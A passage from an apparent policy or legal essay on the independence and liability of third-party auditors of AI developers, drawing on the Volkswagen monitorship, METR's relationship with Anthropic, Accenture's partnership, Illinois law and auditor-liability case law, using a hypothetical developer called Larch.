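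Volkswagen's plea agreement offers another model by requiring the company to accept an independent monitor for up to three years. Volkswagen proposed the candidates, but the Justice Department chose among them and could reject them all. Volkswagen could not hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ended. Illinois law gives the state no say in the choice of auditor and sets no waiting period, so Larch could offer its lead auditor a job the week after receiving a favorable report.

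A tester's independence can be doubtful even when the developer does not pay it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence tests that accountants have to pass. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

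These concerns are serious, but METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This example does not show what would happen if METR discovered something that threatened a major product, and a legal right of access would protect METR better than Anthropic's goodwill.

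Accenture raises a more familiar kind of conflict. In December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An accounting firm generally may not audit a company it has a significant business relationship with. Illinois bars auditors from having a "financial interest" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a partnership like this would disqualify an auditor. Accounting firms are used to such restrictions, and KPMG's comparison of the state laws ends with a warning that the firm may not be allowed to sell some of the services it describes to its own audit clients.

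### Can anyone sue a careless auditor?

An auditor that could lose money over a careless report has a reason to ask for the developer's logs. The developer could usually sue the auditor for breach of contract, but it has little reason to do so if the report was undeservedly good. In that case, the customers and investors who relied on the report are the ones who need a remedy.

Courts have been reluctant to let outsiders who rely on an audit sue the auditor for ordinary negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against accountants who had approved a misleading balance sheet. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants would otherwise owe unlimited damages to an unlimited number of people. In *Bily v. Arthur Young*, the California Supreme Court likewise limited ordinary negligence claims to the auditor's client, though it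 let people whom the auditor specifically meant to influence sue for negligent misrepresentation. A hospital that found Larch's audit report on a website would probably not qualify. The Illinois Act does not give outsiders a right to sue over violations.

Investors have a stronger claim if the audit appears in a registration statement. Section 11 covers accountants, engineers and other professionals who agree to be named as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement. An auditor can avoid liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that what it said was true. If Larch wanted to use its safety audit to sell shares, the auditor would have good reason to compare the 98% figure with the test records before agreeing to be named.

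Heavier liability could also make auditors harder to find. A small nonprofit could not pay billions of dollars after an AI catastrophe, and insurers might refuse to cover that risk. Other firms might protect themselves by writing vague reports. Legislators could cap damages for honest negligence at a multiple of the audit fee and remove the cap for auditors that knowingly approved a false statement. They could also require auditors to list the records they requested and which ones the developer refused. Customers could then see whether an auditor had checked Larch's logs or only read its model card.
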